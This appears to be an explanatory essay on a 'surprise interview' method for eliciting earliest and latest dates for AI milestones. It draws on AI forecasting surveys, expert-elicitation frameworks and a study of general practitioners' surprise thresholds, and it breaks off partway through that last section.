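# Asking when an AI milestone would stop being surprising: a way to elicit earliest and latest dates

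## What the method asks, and why a single date is not enough

Forecasts about artificial intelligence usually give a year by which machines will do a specific thing, or a probability that they will have done it by a given year. Many people who know the field well cannot honestly give either, but an interviewer can ask them what would surprise them. The interviewer picks one AI achievement and goes through the coming years in order. For each year, the interviewer asks whether the forecaster would be surprised if the achievement had happened by then, and whether they would be surprised if it still had not. The years at which the two answers change give an earliest and a latest date.

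In an invented interview set in October 2026, the interviewer asks a forecaster named Marta, who designs robot grippers, in what year a robot will be able to cook in a kitchen it has never been in. The robot gets a printed recipe and a bag of ingredients, and must serve the dish within two hours without human help. It has to succeed in at least eight kitchens out of ten. Marta says she has no idea when this will happen.

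So the interviewer drops that question and asks Marta whether she would be surprised if a robot had passed this test by the end of 2027. She says yes, because the grippers on her bench can't hold a wet onion. She would still be surprised if it had happened by the end of 2028. When the interviewer asks about the end of 2029, she thinks for a while and says she wouldn't really be surprised, because two more generations of hardware might be enough.

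Then the interviewer goes back to 2027 and asks instead whether she would be surprised if no robot had passed by the end of that year. She says of course not, and she keeps saying no, more slowly each time, through 2035. At 2036 she says yes. By then people would have spent ten more years funding work on the problem, and if it were still unsolved, she would conclude that she had misunderstood something about it.

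| By the end of | Surprised if it had happened? | Surprised if it still had not? |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | yes | no |
| 2028 | yes | no |
| 2029 to 2035 | no | no |
| 2036 | no | yes |

The *milestone* is the achievement together with the test for whether it has happened. The middle column holds Marta's answers to the *arrival question*, and the right-hand column holds her answers to the *delay question*. Her *early edge* is 2029, the first year for which she answers "not surprised" to the arrival question. Her *late edge* is 2036, the first year for which she answers "surprised" to the delay question. Her *window* is the span between the two edges. Marta has said which outcomes would make her think again, which is much more informative than "no idea", but she has not promised that the robot cook will arrive inside the window.

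### What a milestone needs

The robot cook test still needs someone to pick the kitchens and decide whether a burnt omelette counts as serving the dish. Three cooks, named in advance, could watch every attempt and rule by majority. The forecast also needs a resolution date, when somebody checks the record and decides whether the event happened in time. For anything forecast to happen by the end of 2036, that date might be 31 January 2037. Without a resolution date, a forecaster who was wrong can always ask for more time.

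Small changes in the test can move the date a long way. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers in 2016 when each of thirty-two narrow milestones would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in under a year if it chose to. A later survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), used the wording "achieved and made public" instead. If a well-resourced robot company could build a kitchen robot within a year but chose not to, the milestone would meet the older wording but not the newer one.

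A test can also be too hard in some ways and too easy in others. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, runs a question on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do most of what human minds can do. In February 2026 its forecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The review criticizes the question's four-part definition of AGI for including general robotic abilities, which lag behind the rest, so AI could take over remote office work well before meeting the definition. It also criticizes the definition for leaving out long projects and new scientific ideas, so a system could meet it and still be no use for most remote jobs.

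In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, deliberately forecasts a milestone without a crisp test. He chooses "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to take over the world if its goals were wrong and fast enough to double the pace of science and technology. When a reader objected that people would argue for years over whether this had happened, Ord answered that crisp definitions have drawbacks too. His example is the milestone "AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs". The forecaster gets stuck on the last one per cent, such as jobs that people reserve for humans for legal reasons, and must then also forecast how that milestone relates to what people care about. Ord's argument seems right for planning but is less persuasive for the surprise interview, since nobody can score a window later if people can't agree whether the milestone occurred.

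### Reading a distribution over years

Marta's colleague Tomas, also fictional, likes numbers. We could give him a hundred counters and a row of boxes, one for each coming year and a last one marked "never", and ask him to spread the counters in proportion to how likely he finds each box. The result is a *probability distribution* over years, in which each counter represents one per cent. The counters in the last box are his *never share*.

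If ten of Tomas's counters lie in the boxes up to and including 2030, he gives the robot cook a 10% chance of arriving by the end of that year. He thinks it nine times as likely that the year will end without one. A *percentile* is the year by which a given percentage of the counters has piled up, so 2030 is his 10th percentile. If fifty counters lie in the boxes up to 2037, then 2037 is his 50th percentile, or *median*. *Through a Glass Darkly*, an article on AI forecasts in the magazine Asterisk, explains that a forecaster who gives a 50% date is about as likely to be too early as too late. If the ninetieth counter lies in the box for 2055, the years from 2030 to 2055 are his 80% interval, with about one chance in ten on either side.

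People who publish their views on AI sometimes give only a few percentiles and leave readers to work out the probabilities between them. The blog post *My AI Opinions* gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, defining AGI as AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs. This implies a 25% chance that AGI arrives between 2027 and 2034, a 25% chance that it arrives between 2034 and 2045, and a 25% chance that it arrives after 2045 or never.

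A single statement of this kind can hardly be shown to be wrong. If the robot cook turns up in 2029, Tomas can point out that he gave it a ten per cent chance. But if he makes a hundred ten-per-cent statements on different subjects, about ten should come true. If thirty do, his ten per cent estimates were too low. *Calibration* is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the forecasts come true, so judging it takes many forecasts.

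### Why one date misleads

The objection to relying on a single best guess is old and not specific to AI. *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data*, a paper from Dstl, the British government's defence laboratory, points out that an expert may be extremely sure of an estimate or hardly sure at all, and the figure alone doesn't show which.

AI dates are also hard to sum up in one year because the distributions are lopsided, with a peak in the next few years and a long tail. Ord uses the published forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* who is well known for predicting early dates. It concerns AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. The most likely single year is 2028, yet Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that such AI will exist by then. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval starts in 2027 and ends after 2050. A newspaper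 that printed only the most likely year would be giving a date by which Kokotajlo thinks such AI will probably not exist. If it printed only the median, which was four years away when Ord wrote, most readers would take it to mean "three to five years" and would not learn that Kokotajlo sees a one in ten chance of it taking more than 25 years.

Planning around a single date has the same problem. Ord sorts Kokotajlo's probabilities by American presidential term: 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after, and 24% for everything later. On these numbers, a planner who prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

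Ord uses *AI 2027* as an example of how the public treats a named year. When its authors wrote it, they considered 2027 early but plausible, and it was no longer their median estimate. Many news outlets still reported it as a sharp prediction. Ord expects people to write off the authors, and perhaps everyone close to them, if 2027 passes uneventfully, because most people treat a named year as the point after which they can complain.

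His remedy is to hold "broad timelines", a distribution spread over a wide range of years. First, informed and intelligent people continue to disagree about AI dates, so anyone with a narrow range must assume that they see the matter more clearly than many of their equals. Second, many of those people, including Kokotajlo, have wide distributions themselves. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred.

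The argument from disagreement is weaker than it looks, because some of the disagreement comes from using different definitions and asking at different times. In the 80,000 Hours review, the date by which each group gives AGI a 25% chance ranges from 2026 for the heads of AI companies to the late 2040s for a panel of forecasters with strong records on political events. But the company heads spoke in January 2025 and had no clear definition, while the panel answered in 2022, before ChatGPT, using a definition that included robotics. Much of that gap might close if everyone answered the same question on the same day. The width of one person's own distribution is better evidence, because it reflects a single definition and a single day.

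A wide range is also hard to prove wrong, since almost any outcome would fit an interval of three to a hundred years. Ord gives good reasons to refuse a single date, but they don't settle how wide the range should be, and only a record of past forecasts can help with that. He also warns of a misuse that applies equally to a window. A minister who hears that experts find both early and late dates credible may feel free to assume whichever is convenient. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears of a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year and carries on as if it won't.

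### What two edges offer, and what remains in doubt

Most people find probability distributions difficult. One reader of Ord's essay complained that explaining one to friends would take an hour. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters "can't rule out" the event before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. This is nearly a window with an earliest and a latest date, and it uses no percentages.

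People in the industry already talk like this unprompted. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the newspaper *Die Welt* that he would be "very surprised" if there were no extraordinarily capable models, able to do things humans cannot, by 2030, as Fortune (2025) reported. This answers the delay question but not the arrival question, which nobody asked him, and it gives no test for "extraordinarily capable". His wording, "by the end of this decade, by 2030", also leaves a year's doubt about the deadline. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, came closer to giving both an earliest and a latest date. In a statement from early 2025 that Ord quotes, he expected AI comparable to a country of geniuses "possibly by 2026 or 2027" and almost certainly no later than 2030. The interview turns this habit into a procedure, with a fixed milestone and year-by-year questions about both arrival and delay.

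It should also make disagreements easier to find. Suppose Tomas does the same interview and gives a window of 2029 to 2045, while Marta's is 2029 to 2036. They agree about how soon a robot cook could come but differ about what could delay it, so the interviewer can ask Tomas what he imagines is still in the way in 2040. Perhaps he is thinking of delays from insurers, while she is considering only the robot's hands. If they had each named a single year, say 2032 and 2037, they would know little more than that they disagreed by five years.

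The method depends on things that the interview alone cannot establish. People may differ in how unlikely an event must be to surprise them. If Marta is surprised by anything she gave less than one chance in four, and Tomas only by things below one in twenty, then identical windows from the two of them would express different beliefs. The windows may also be badly calibrated, since a person can answer questions about surprise easily and still give windows that are far too narrow to contain most milestones. Finally, a forecaster who suspects that the robot cook will never come may keep answering "not surprised" to the delay question, however late the proposed date, and so never reach a late edge.

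A search of survey reports and forum posts found no published description of the full method and no trial of it on AI milestones, though the search may have missed one. For now, the idea has no known author. Without direct evidence, the claims below about the method's accuracy are inferences from related methods.

The main AI surveys are less similar to this method because they ask for numbers. Some questions in *Forecasting AI Progress* gave a horizon of one, five or ten years and asked how likely the milestone was by then, while others gave a probability of 10%, 50% or 90% and asked how many years it would take to reach that probability. Older polls sometimes asked for only an earliest or latest date, without a probability. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reproduces questions about "the earliest" that machines would simulate human learning from AI@50, a conference that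 included the surviving participants of the 1956 Dartmouth meeting on AI. That wording doesn't specify whether to give the earliest conceivable date or the earliest believable one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has put his own dates on AI predictions.

Closer precedents come from the formal questioning of experts. To reduce overconfidence, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) asked specialists for the lowest value they found realistically plausible, then the highest, and then how confident they were that the truth lay between the two. The quantities were inputs to a risk model, though, and the last question still required a percentage. In *Uncertainty representation for early phase clinical test evaluations* (2020), two respiratory consultants gave a median and the limits outside which they would judge the true value "unlikely" to lie. An everyday word set those limits,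 as "surprised" does in Marta's interview, but the consultants were estimating clinical quantities, which, unlike the date of a robot cook, could not turn out to be "never".

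## From yes-or-no answers to an earliest and a latest date

Marta's interview follows a procedure that an interviewer can repeat with any forecaster and any milestone:

1. Fix the milestone. Write down the achievement, the test, the judges and the resolution date. Choose the first year to ask about and an outer year at which to stop.
2. Put the arrival question for the end of the first year, then for the next, until the answer changes from "surprised" to "not surprised". That year is the early edge. If the very first answer is "not surprised", the first year is the early edge.
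3. Go back to the first year and put the delay question in the same way, until the answer changes from "not surprised" to "surprised". That year is the late edge. If the outer year comes first, note that there is no late edge up to that year.
4. Ask about a few years beyond each edge, to check that neither answer changes back.
5. Record both edges, the date of the interview and the exact wording.

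The check in step 4 works because a milestone that has happened by the end of 2029 has also happened by the end of 2031. If the first would not surprise Marta, the second shouldn't either. Likewise, if there is still no robot cook at the end of 2038, there was none at the end of 2036 either, so once its absence would surprise her, it should also surprise her at every later date. If she changes back, the interviewer reads out both answers and asks which one she wants to keep. She may have taken "by the end of 2031" to mean "during 2031".

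Another check comes from the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), a set of templates and software for questioning experts. In its first step, described in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019), each expert writes down a lower and an upper limit, chosen so that a true value outside them would be "very surprising". The facilitator then asks the experts to imagine that somebody has determined the value and found it just outside those limits. An expert who would believe this result, rather than suspect an error in the method or the report, should widen the range. Marta's interviewer could ask her to imagine that a robot passed the test in December 2028. If her first thought is that the judges were lenient, she can keep 2029 as her earliest date.

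SHELF uses this range only as a warm-up, to make experts consider all the possibilities before the main questions, so it doesn't matter whether they take "very surprising" to mean one chance in twenty or one in a hundred. The difference matters a great deal in the surprise interview, where the range is the final result.

The interview date in step 5 matters because a forecast with a fixed deadline changes meaning as the deadline approaches. *Introducing Rolling Question Formats* (2021), from the crowd-forecasting site Foretell, gives the example of a 10% chance of a shooting conflict by 30 September. That forecast covers three months of risk if made on 1 July, but only two weeks if made on 15 September.

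### The edges as points on a curve

Let F(t) be the probability that the milestone has occurred by the end of year t. In Tomas's row of boxes, F(2030) is 10%, because ten counters have piled up by then. F(t) can rise or stay level from one year to the next, but it can't fall.

Suppose that the forecaster calls an outcome surprising when its probability is below a fixed level θ, the *surprise threshold*. The arrival question for year t concerns an outcome with probability F(t), and the delay question concerns one with probability 1 − F(t). This gives a formula for each edge:

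- early edge = the first year t with F(t) ≥ θ
- late edge = the first year t with 1 − F(t) ≤ θ

(Someone whose probability sits exactly on the threshold could answer either way. The formulas count a tie as "not surprised" for arrival and "surprised" for delay.)

E is the earliest year in the window and L is the latest. Arrival by the end of the year before E would still have surprised the forecaster, so its probability, F(E − 1), is below θ. The chance that the milestone has not arrived by the end of L is at most θ, so F(L) is at least 1 − θ. The probability that the milestone arrives inside the window is F(L) − F(E − 1), which is therefore more than 1 − 2θ. If Marta's threshold were 10%, she would be giving a probability of more than 80% to a robot cook arriving between the first day of 2029 and the last day of 2036. The window has to include all of 2029, because starting it at the end of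 that year leaves out the chance of arrival during 2029, and the remaining probability is no longer guaranteed to exceed 80%.

The same reasoning can be used to check a forecaster's answers for any single year. With a threshold of 50% or less, nobody can be surprised both if the milestone has arrived by that date and if it hasn't, because the two probabilities add up to one and can't both be below one half. A forecaster who answers "surprised" to both questions for 2032 has misunderstood one of them or isn't using the word to mean a probability below one half.

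A third invented forecaster, Ines, illustrates the effect of the threshold. She believes the milestone has a 7% chance of arriving in each year if it hasn't arrived already. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after t years is 0.93^t, so F(t) = 1 − 0.93^t.

| Year t | Has happened by the end of t | Has still not happened | Happens in t itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0% | 93.0% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 13.5% | 86.5% | 6.5% |
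| 3 | 19.6% | 80.4% | 6.1% |
| 4 | 25.2% | 74.8% | 5.6% |
| 9 | 48.0% | 52.0% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 51.6% | 48.4% | 3.6% |
| 19 | 74.8% | 25.2% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 76.6% | 23.4% | 1.8% |
| 31 | 89.5% | 10.5% | 0.8% |
| 32 | 90.2% | 9.8% | 0.7% |

If her threshold is 10%, the milestone's arrival by the end of year 1 would surprise her, but its arrival by the end of year 2 would not. Its continued absence would first surprise her at the end of year 32. Her window therefore runs from year 2 to year 32 and holds 83% of her probability, slightly more than the guaranteed 80% because the edges fall on whole years. With a threshold of 25%, the window runs from year 4 to year 20 and holds 57%. With a threshold of 50%, both edges fall on year 10, her median, and the guaranteed probability, 1 − 2θ, is zero. The window lasts thirty-one years, seventeen years or one year, even though her beliefs are the same in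 all three cases, so nobody can turn the window into a probability without an estimate of θ.

### Why asking about single years fails

On the probability reading, it doesn't work to ask the *single-year question*, "If this happened in year t itself, would you be surprised?" The probabilities in the last column of the table never exceed 7%, and they keep shrinking because each later year can only get a share of the probability that remains after the earlier ones. With a threshold of 10%, arrival would surprise Ines in every year, yet she gives the milestone a 97% chance of arriving within fifty years. An interviewer who had only these answers might conclude that she never expects it to arrive.

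The answers depend on the length of the period, which the interviewer chose arbitrarily. If the interviewer asks about decades, Ines gives 52% to the first, 25% to the second and 12% to the third, and arrival in any of them wouldn't surprise her. If the interviewer asks about months, she gives each month less than 1%. The arrival question avoids this problem because its period always starts now and grows until it contains enough probability. Asking it month by month would only give a more precise earliest date.

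The single-year question still fails if we add "supposing it hadn't happened before". Ines's probability is then 7% in every year, so she would be surprised whichever year it happened.

Foretell does ask about fixed periods, such as the next six months, and renews the question each month. It uses this format for standing risks like a conflict in the South China Sea, where any deadline would be arbitrary. The format works because forecasters enter a probability, so Ines could enter 7%. If she could only say whether she'd be surprised, she would give the same answer for 7% as for 0.1%.

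### Separate thresholds and grades of surprise

A person may use different thresholds for arrivals and delays. If the thresholds are θ₁ for arrival and θ₂ for delay, the same subtraction shows that the window holds more than 1 − θ₁ − θ₂ of the person's probability. Suppose Ines is surprised by arrivals with a probability below 10% and by delays with a probability below 25%. Her window then runs from year 2 to year 20 and must hold at least 65% of her probability (it holds 70%).

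An interviewer could also deliberately use different thresholds for the early and late dates. A regulator who mainly worries about early arrival might ask Ines which early dates would leave her "very surprised" and which late dates would leave her just "surprised".

People already grade their surprise informally. In *Inner Simulator / Surprise-o-meter*, Raemon describes a technique from CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, in which you check how surprised you would be by a particular outcome, which helps you imagine in advance how a plan might fail. In the interview, grades would give extra points on the curve. Suppose Ines is "very surprised" by anything below 10% and at least "mildly surprised" by anything below 25%. One pass through the years then gives four points instead of two: 10% by year 2, 25% by year 4, 75% by year 20 and 90% by year 32. The window for "mildly" must fit inside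 the window for "very", which the interviewer can also check.

It's less clear that people distinguish between grades of surprise. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* reports a small exercise in which people on training courses played a taxi driver taking a customer to Heathrow, a trip of 33 minutes in usual traffic. They gave a journey time they were 95% confident of not exceeding, and another they were "almost sure" of not exceeding. The average answer to the first question was about 90 minutes, whichever question came first. People moved up or down from that first figure only when they heard the second question. A forecaster who gives different years for "mildly" and "very" surprising may likewise be reacting to being asked twice.

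Choosing a grade of surprise also involves a trade-off between ease of answering and accuracy of the window. *Assurance for clinical trial design with normally distributed outcomes* (2017) notes that calibration tends to get worse as percentiles become more extreme, which favours asking about "mildly surprised". But its authors asked for the 5th and 95th percentiles because, in their experience, experts may find moderate percentiles harder to judge. If the same holds for surprise, forecasters will find "very surprised" easier to answer but will get it wrong more often.

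### Asking fewer questions

With a threshold of 10%, Ines's interview takes two arrival questions and thirty-two delay questions, not counting any checks. *Bisection* is quicker. The interviewer asks about a year in the middle of the range, discards the half that the answer rules out, and repeats.

Suppose the outer year is 63. The interviewer asks Ines the delay question for year 32, and she says she'd be surprised, so her late edge is year 32 or earlier. She would not be surprised at years 16, 24, 28, 30 or 31, so the late edge is year 32. With a threshold of 50% or less, the early edge can't come after the late edge, so the interviewer asks the arrival question for years 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Ines is surprised only at year 1. This takes eleven questions instead of thirty-four. Doubling the span of years would add only one question per edge.

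Bisection saves questions, but it assumes that each answer changes only once. When the interviewer goes year by year, they can see Marta hesitate as she nears an edge, and a stray answer stands out from those around it. In a bisection, one careless answer at year 32 sends the search into the wrong half, and the later questions may not expose the mistake. Two or three extra questions on either side of each edge would catch most such slips. Bisection also opens with a distant year, which may pull people's dates towards it.

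Bisection here means that the interviewer halves the span of years, but the word has another meaning in this field. In the bisection method that Dstl recommends, the expert divides the probability in half to find the median, then divides each half again.

### Fitting a curve

A few points already outline the curve of F(t), and *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (2021) notes that this is true of experts' probabilities in general. To fill in the years between the points, analysts choose a family of curves and pick the member that fits best, usually by *least squares*, which selects the curve with the smallest total of squared gaps between it and the points. SHELF's software tries several families, including the bell-shaped normal curve and lopsided ones such as the log-normal and the gamma. SHELF's website lists a release of the software from April 2026.

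AI forecasters do this too. AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, fits a gamma curve to each respondent's three pairs of years and probabilities, then averages the curves. Foretell fits a skewed bell curve to 10%, 50% and 90% points.

A constant yearly chance is the natural family to fit to Ines's four points. Least squares puts that chance at 6.7%, close to the true 7%. The small error arises because the questions were asked in whole years. An analyst who enters "10% by year 2" treats it as exact, but the answers show only that F was below 10% after one year and at least 10% after two, and the true figure for year 2 is 13.5%. Near the early edge, a single year is a large part of the wait, so the interviewer should ask about half-years there.

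The position of the points matters as well as their number. Pitcan (2026), in *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation*, studied experts who give example values and say how plausible each is. In simulations with a bell curve, spreading the examples evenly over two standard deviations either side of the centre cut the squared error by about a third, compared with drawing them at random from the expert's belief. Spreading them over three standard deviations gave no improvement. When Pitcan assumed that even reports about implausible values contain some error, the best pair of points lay between 1.1 and 1.6 standard deviations from the centre.

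On a bell curve, a 10% threshold places the two edges 1.3 standard deviations from the mean, inside that band. This is mildly encouraging, but Pitcan's experts rate individual values, while Marta answers questions about the whole period up to a given year. It probably still holds here that questions about years a forecaster finds almost impossible add very little.

Fitting the curve to a third point can also change the width of the interval. In *Uncertainty representation for early phase clinical test evaluations*, curves fitted to two of the consultants' figures gave wider intervals than curves fitted to three.

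### Cost and output compared with asking for percentiles

In a standard SHELF interview, the expert gives five numbers for each quantity: the two limits, the median, and the *quartiles*, which are the 25th and 75th percentiles. Dstl suggests using a bet to find the lower quartile. The expert places a divider below the median so that they would be equally happy to bet £10 that the true value lies below the divider or that it lies between the divider and the median. Afterwards, the facilitator shows the expert the fitted curve, points to its 5th and 95th percentiles, and asks whether values that extreme are unlikely.

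Experts need training for this. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* describes a 2014 workshop for the Department of Health in which five experts estimated the number of long-term illnesses among people aged 85 and over in 2035. They spent the morning on training, a practice round and a review of the evidence, and began work on the estimate itself at 14:15. The European Food Safety Authority once emailed experts written instructions, and their answers showed that they had either not read them or not fully understood them. Even analysts can find quartiles hard. When Dstl asked four of its own to estimate the road distance between Wembley Stadium and Old Trafford, they struggled at first to understand the quartile questions.

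To avoid confusing experts, Dstl suggests asking for the value they think most likely instead of the median. The two are the same when the curve is symmetrical, but this shortcut would give badly wrong medians for AI dates. For example, Ines's most likely single year is year 1, but her median is year 10.

Marta needed no training and never had to name a percentage. Her interview is closest to what *Utilising Deep Learning to Elicit Expert Uncertainty* (Falconer, Frank and colleagues, 2025) calls "indirect" questioning, in which experts rank events or place bets instead of describing a distribution. Falconer and colleagues say this requires less statistical knowledge, but they warn that hypothetical choices often give experts little reason to be accurate. The warning applies to Marta, who loses nothing if she answers carelessly.

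The surprise interview also yields less per question. AI surveys usually get three points on the curve from three questions, either *fixed-years questions*, which specify the year, or *fixed-probabilities questions*, which specify the probability. The interview specifies the year, leaves the probability implied by the word "surprised", and needs about eleven questions to find two points. It is a worse choice for someone who can answer the numerical questions sensibly.

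The evidence is mixed on which numerical format is better. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) cites one comparison in which experts did better when they found the medians of successive ranges than when they gave probabilities for fixed ranges. In another, based on 345 historical data points, the fixed-range method did better.

An experiment in *More-Or-Less Elicitation (MOLE)* (Welsh, Lee and Begg, 2008) gives some reason to prefer simple judgments. Thirty-six students estimated how many circles, between 100 and 300, were on a screen. When they named a minimum and a maximum themselves, they were over 70% confident on average, but only 24% to 29% of their ranges contained the true number. In the MOLE version, they saw two numbers and said which was closer to the truth and how confident they were. A student certain that 135 was closer than 150 ruled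 out everything above 142.5, much as one answer in a bisection rules out a block of years. After ten such choices, the remaining range contained the true number 90.6% of the time.

Some of that success came from the MOLE ranges being much wider and from the program drawing its numbers from 0 to 400, which limited how far off anyone could be. The students also spent longer looking at the circles. But the peaks of their MOLE estimates rose and fell with the true numbers, with a correlation of 0.64, while the centres of their directly stated ranges barely did, and width alone can't explain that difference. The result supports Marta's interview only indirectly, because the students were judging something in front of them and stated their confidence in percentages.

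Two dates are still a reasonable summary of a forecast. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends against reducing a survey to the year when the chance of advanced AI reaches 50%. Its suggested summary gives a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. A forecaster with that view and a threshold of 20% would give 2048 as the earliest date and 2103 as the latest.

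### What two edges leave out

An analyst can't recover the median from the two edges alone. For a normal curve with mean m and standard deviation s, the edges give two equations, m + s·z(θ) = E and m + s·z(1 − θ) = L, where z(p) is the number of standard deviations from the mean at which the curve reaches probability p. With Ines's edges of 2 and 32 and a threshold of 10%, the solution is a mean of 17 years and a standard deviation of 11.7. Since a normal curve is symmetrical, its median is also 17 years. But this curve also puts about 7% of the probability before the interview, which is absurd.

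The median is 8 years for a log-normal curve through the same two points and about 11 for a Weibull curve, which engineers use to model the time until a part fails. Ines's own median is 10. All of these curves fit her answers.

The interviewer could get the median by also asking in which year the forecaster would be as surprised to learn that the milestone had been reached as to learn that it hadn't. If the forecaster has the same standard of surprise for arrivals and delays, equal surprise means equal probability, so the answer is the year in which F(t) passes 50%, whatever the value of θ. This question is harder than the others because the forecaster has to compare two reactions.

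The two edges also don't show whether a forecast has a second peak. Bruno, another invented forecaster, thinks that present methods will either reach the milestone within five years or fail, in which case the field will need a new idea that takes decades. Of his hundred counters, he puts 5 in year 1, 45 across years 2 to 5, none in years 6 to 24, and 42 across years 25 to 32, leaving 8 for later years or never. With a threshold of 10%, his window runs from year 2 to year 32, the same as Ines's, although she gives the milestone a 52% chance of arriving in years 6 to 24 and he gives it none.

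Grades of surprise wouldn't expose the gap reliably. Bruno's inner late edge would be year 29 and Ines's year 20, but he could just as well have a longer tail. The interviewer would have to ask about the gap directly: "If this happened in years 6 to 24, would you be surprised?" Bruno would say yes and Ines no. But the interviewer won't know which years to ask about unless Bruno has explained why he thinks the milestone might be delayed.

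## What probability the word "surprised" stands for

To turn a window into a probability, an analyst needs an estimate of θ, the surprise threshold. We found no published measurement of θ for AI forecasters. However, doctors routinely say whether they would be surprised if a patient died within a given period, and researchers have compared these answers with the doctors' stated probabilities and with which patients died.

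### The doctors' question

According to *The utility of the surprise question* (van Lummel, Ietswaard and colleagues, 2022), Lynn and colleagues proposed asking "Would I be surprised if this patient died within 12 months?" to find patients who might benefit from palliative care, which aims to improve quality of life for people with life-threatening illnesses. A doctor who would not be surprised considers offering that care, or at least talking with the patient about what they want. In the terms used for Marta's interview, the question is an arrival question about a death, with one deadline instead of a series of years.

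Doctors tend to overestimate how long patients will live. According to Gupta, Burgess and colleagues (2024) in *The Surprise Question and clinician-predicted prognosis*, the surprise question tries to counter this by asking whether death is possible, not whether it is likely. A doctor can then start planning for a death without predicting one. Doctors who used the question this way would have a low threshold for saying they would not be surprised, since a death with one chance in ten is plainly possible.

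### Where general practitioners stop being surprised

To find out what doctors mean by "surprised", White, Oostendorp and colleagues (2021) recruited general practitioners in six European countries for *An online international comparison of palliative care identification in primary care*. Each doctor read summaries of 20 invented patients, in random order, with illnesses such as cancer, heart failure and dementia. For each patient, the doctor said whether death within 12 months would be a surprise, then whether survival beyond 12 months would be, and then gave a probability of death from 0% to 100%. Of the 307 doctors who started, the analysis included the 250 who completed at least 15 summaries.

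The study's protocol, *An online international comparison of thresholds for triggering a negative response* (White, Oostendorp and colleagues, 2019), explains how to calculate a doctor's threshold. The researchers sort the patients by the probability of death the doctor gave each one, and the threshold is the point above which every answer is "not surprised". One example doctor answers "surprised" for every patient up to 60% and "not surprised" for every patient above that, so the threshold is 60%. Another first answers "not surprised" at 30% and wavers until 60%, which also gives a threshold of 60%, but with an inconsistent band 30 points wide. A third wavers from 10% to 95% and gets a threshold of 95%.

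The 250 real doctors had a mean threshold of 49.8%, with a standard deviation of 22.7 points. The inconsistent band was 17 points wide on average, with a standard deviation of 22.4. Only 113 doctors, or 45%, switched from "surprised" to "not surprised" and never switched back.

| Country | Doctors | Mean threshold (SD) | Mean inconsistent band (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 30 | 40.6% (26.0) | 16.5 (25.8) |
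| Belgium (Flanders) | 33 | 45.2% (24.5) | 13.3 (24.1) |
| United Kingdom | 60 | 45.2% (18.9) | 14.3 (18.6) |
| Switzerland | 11 | 48.2% (21.2) | 15.9 (19.6) |
| Germany | 18 | 50.3% (22.1) | 15.0 (24.9) |
| Italy | 97 | 57.0% (21.9) | 20.4 (22.9) |

The Italian threshold was significantly higher than the others and stayed about 11 points above the Flemish one after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, training and experience. The width of the band did not differ significantly between countries. Older doctors had higher thresholds, by about 0.3 points per year of age, but only in the analysis that looked at age alone. The Italian doctors were also the oldest, with a median age of 62, so the effects of country and age are hard to separate.

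The country figures are rough because White and colleagues recruited fewer than the 600 doctors they wanted, used different recruitment methods in different places, and could not rule out that translations of "surprised" differ in strength.

The average of 49.8% is also easy to misread, because it marks the top of the range in which doctors answered inconsistently. On average, that range ran from about 33% to 50%. A single stray "surprised" for a very ill patient can raise a doctor's threshold a lot, as the protocol's third example shows. The study also reports answers for individual patients, which suggest a lower figure.

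| Average probability of death the doctors gave | Invented patients | Doctors who would not be surprised |
|---|---|---|
| 18% to 25% | 3 | 6% to 20% |
| 38% to 45% | 6 | 54% to 68% |
| 49% to 53% | 5 | 73% to 84% |
| 62% to 91% | 6 | 88% to 98% |

At a probability of about 50%, roughly three in four doctors were no longer surprised. Linear interpolation between the patients at 25% and 38% gives an even split among doctors at about 36%. No patient fell between those two, so 36% is an estimate, but it is probably a better guide to a typical θ than 50%. Both figures are far above the 10% that would count as "possible".

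### What such a threshold does to a window

A threshold of 50% makes the method useless, because it shrinks the window to a single year. At 36%, Ines's window runs from year 7 to year 15 and holds 31% of her probability, which leaves about a two in three chance that the milestone arrives outside it.

If the threshold is above 50%, the latest date falls before the earliest. With the Italian average of 57%, Ines would be surprised by the milestone's absence from year 8 onwards and by its arrival before year 12, so both outcomes would surprise her in years 8 to 11. At least a quarter of the doctors had thresholds of 65% or more, so an interviewer who gets such answers shouldn't assume the forecaster misheard the question.

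People also differ in their thresholds, and a better average would not solve that problem. The middle half of the doctors had thresholds between 30% and 65%. Two forecasters at the ends of that range could both give 2029 as their early edge and appear to agree, even though one meant that the milestone had at least a 30% chance of happening by then and the other meant at least 65%.

### Doctors who answered both questions

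These calculations assume that people use the same threshold for arrivals and delays. The medical equivalent of the delay question is "Would I be surprised if this patient were still alive after 12 months?" *Adding a second surprise question* (Weijers, Veldhoven and colleagues, 2018), a pilot trial with invented cases, found that asking this question led general practitioners to plan palliative care more thoroughly. Two later studies used it on real patients.

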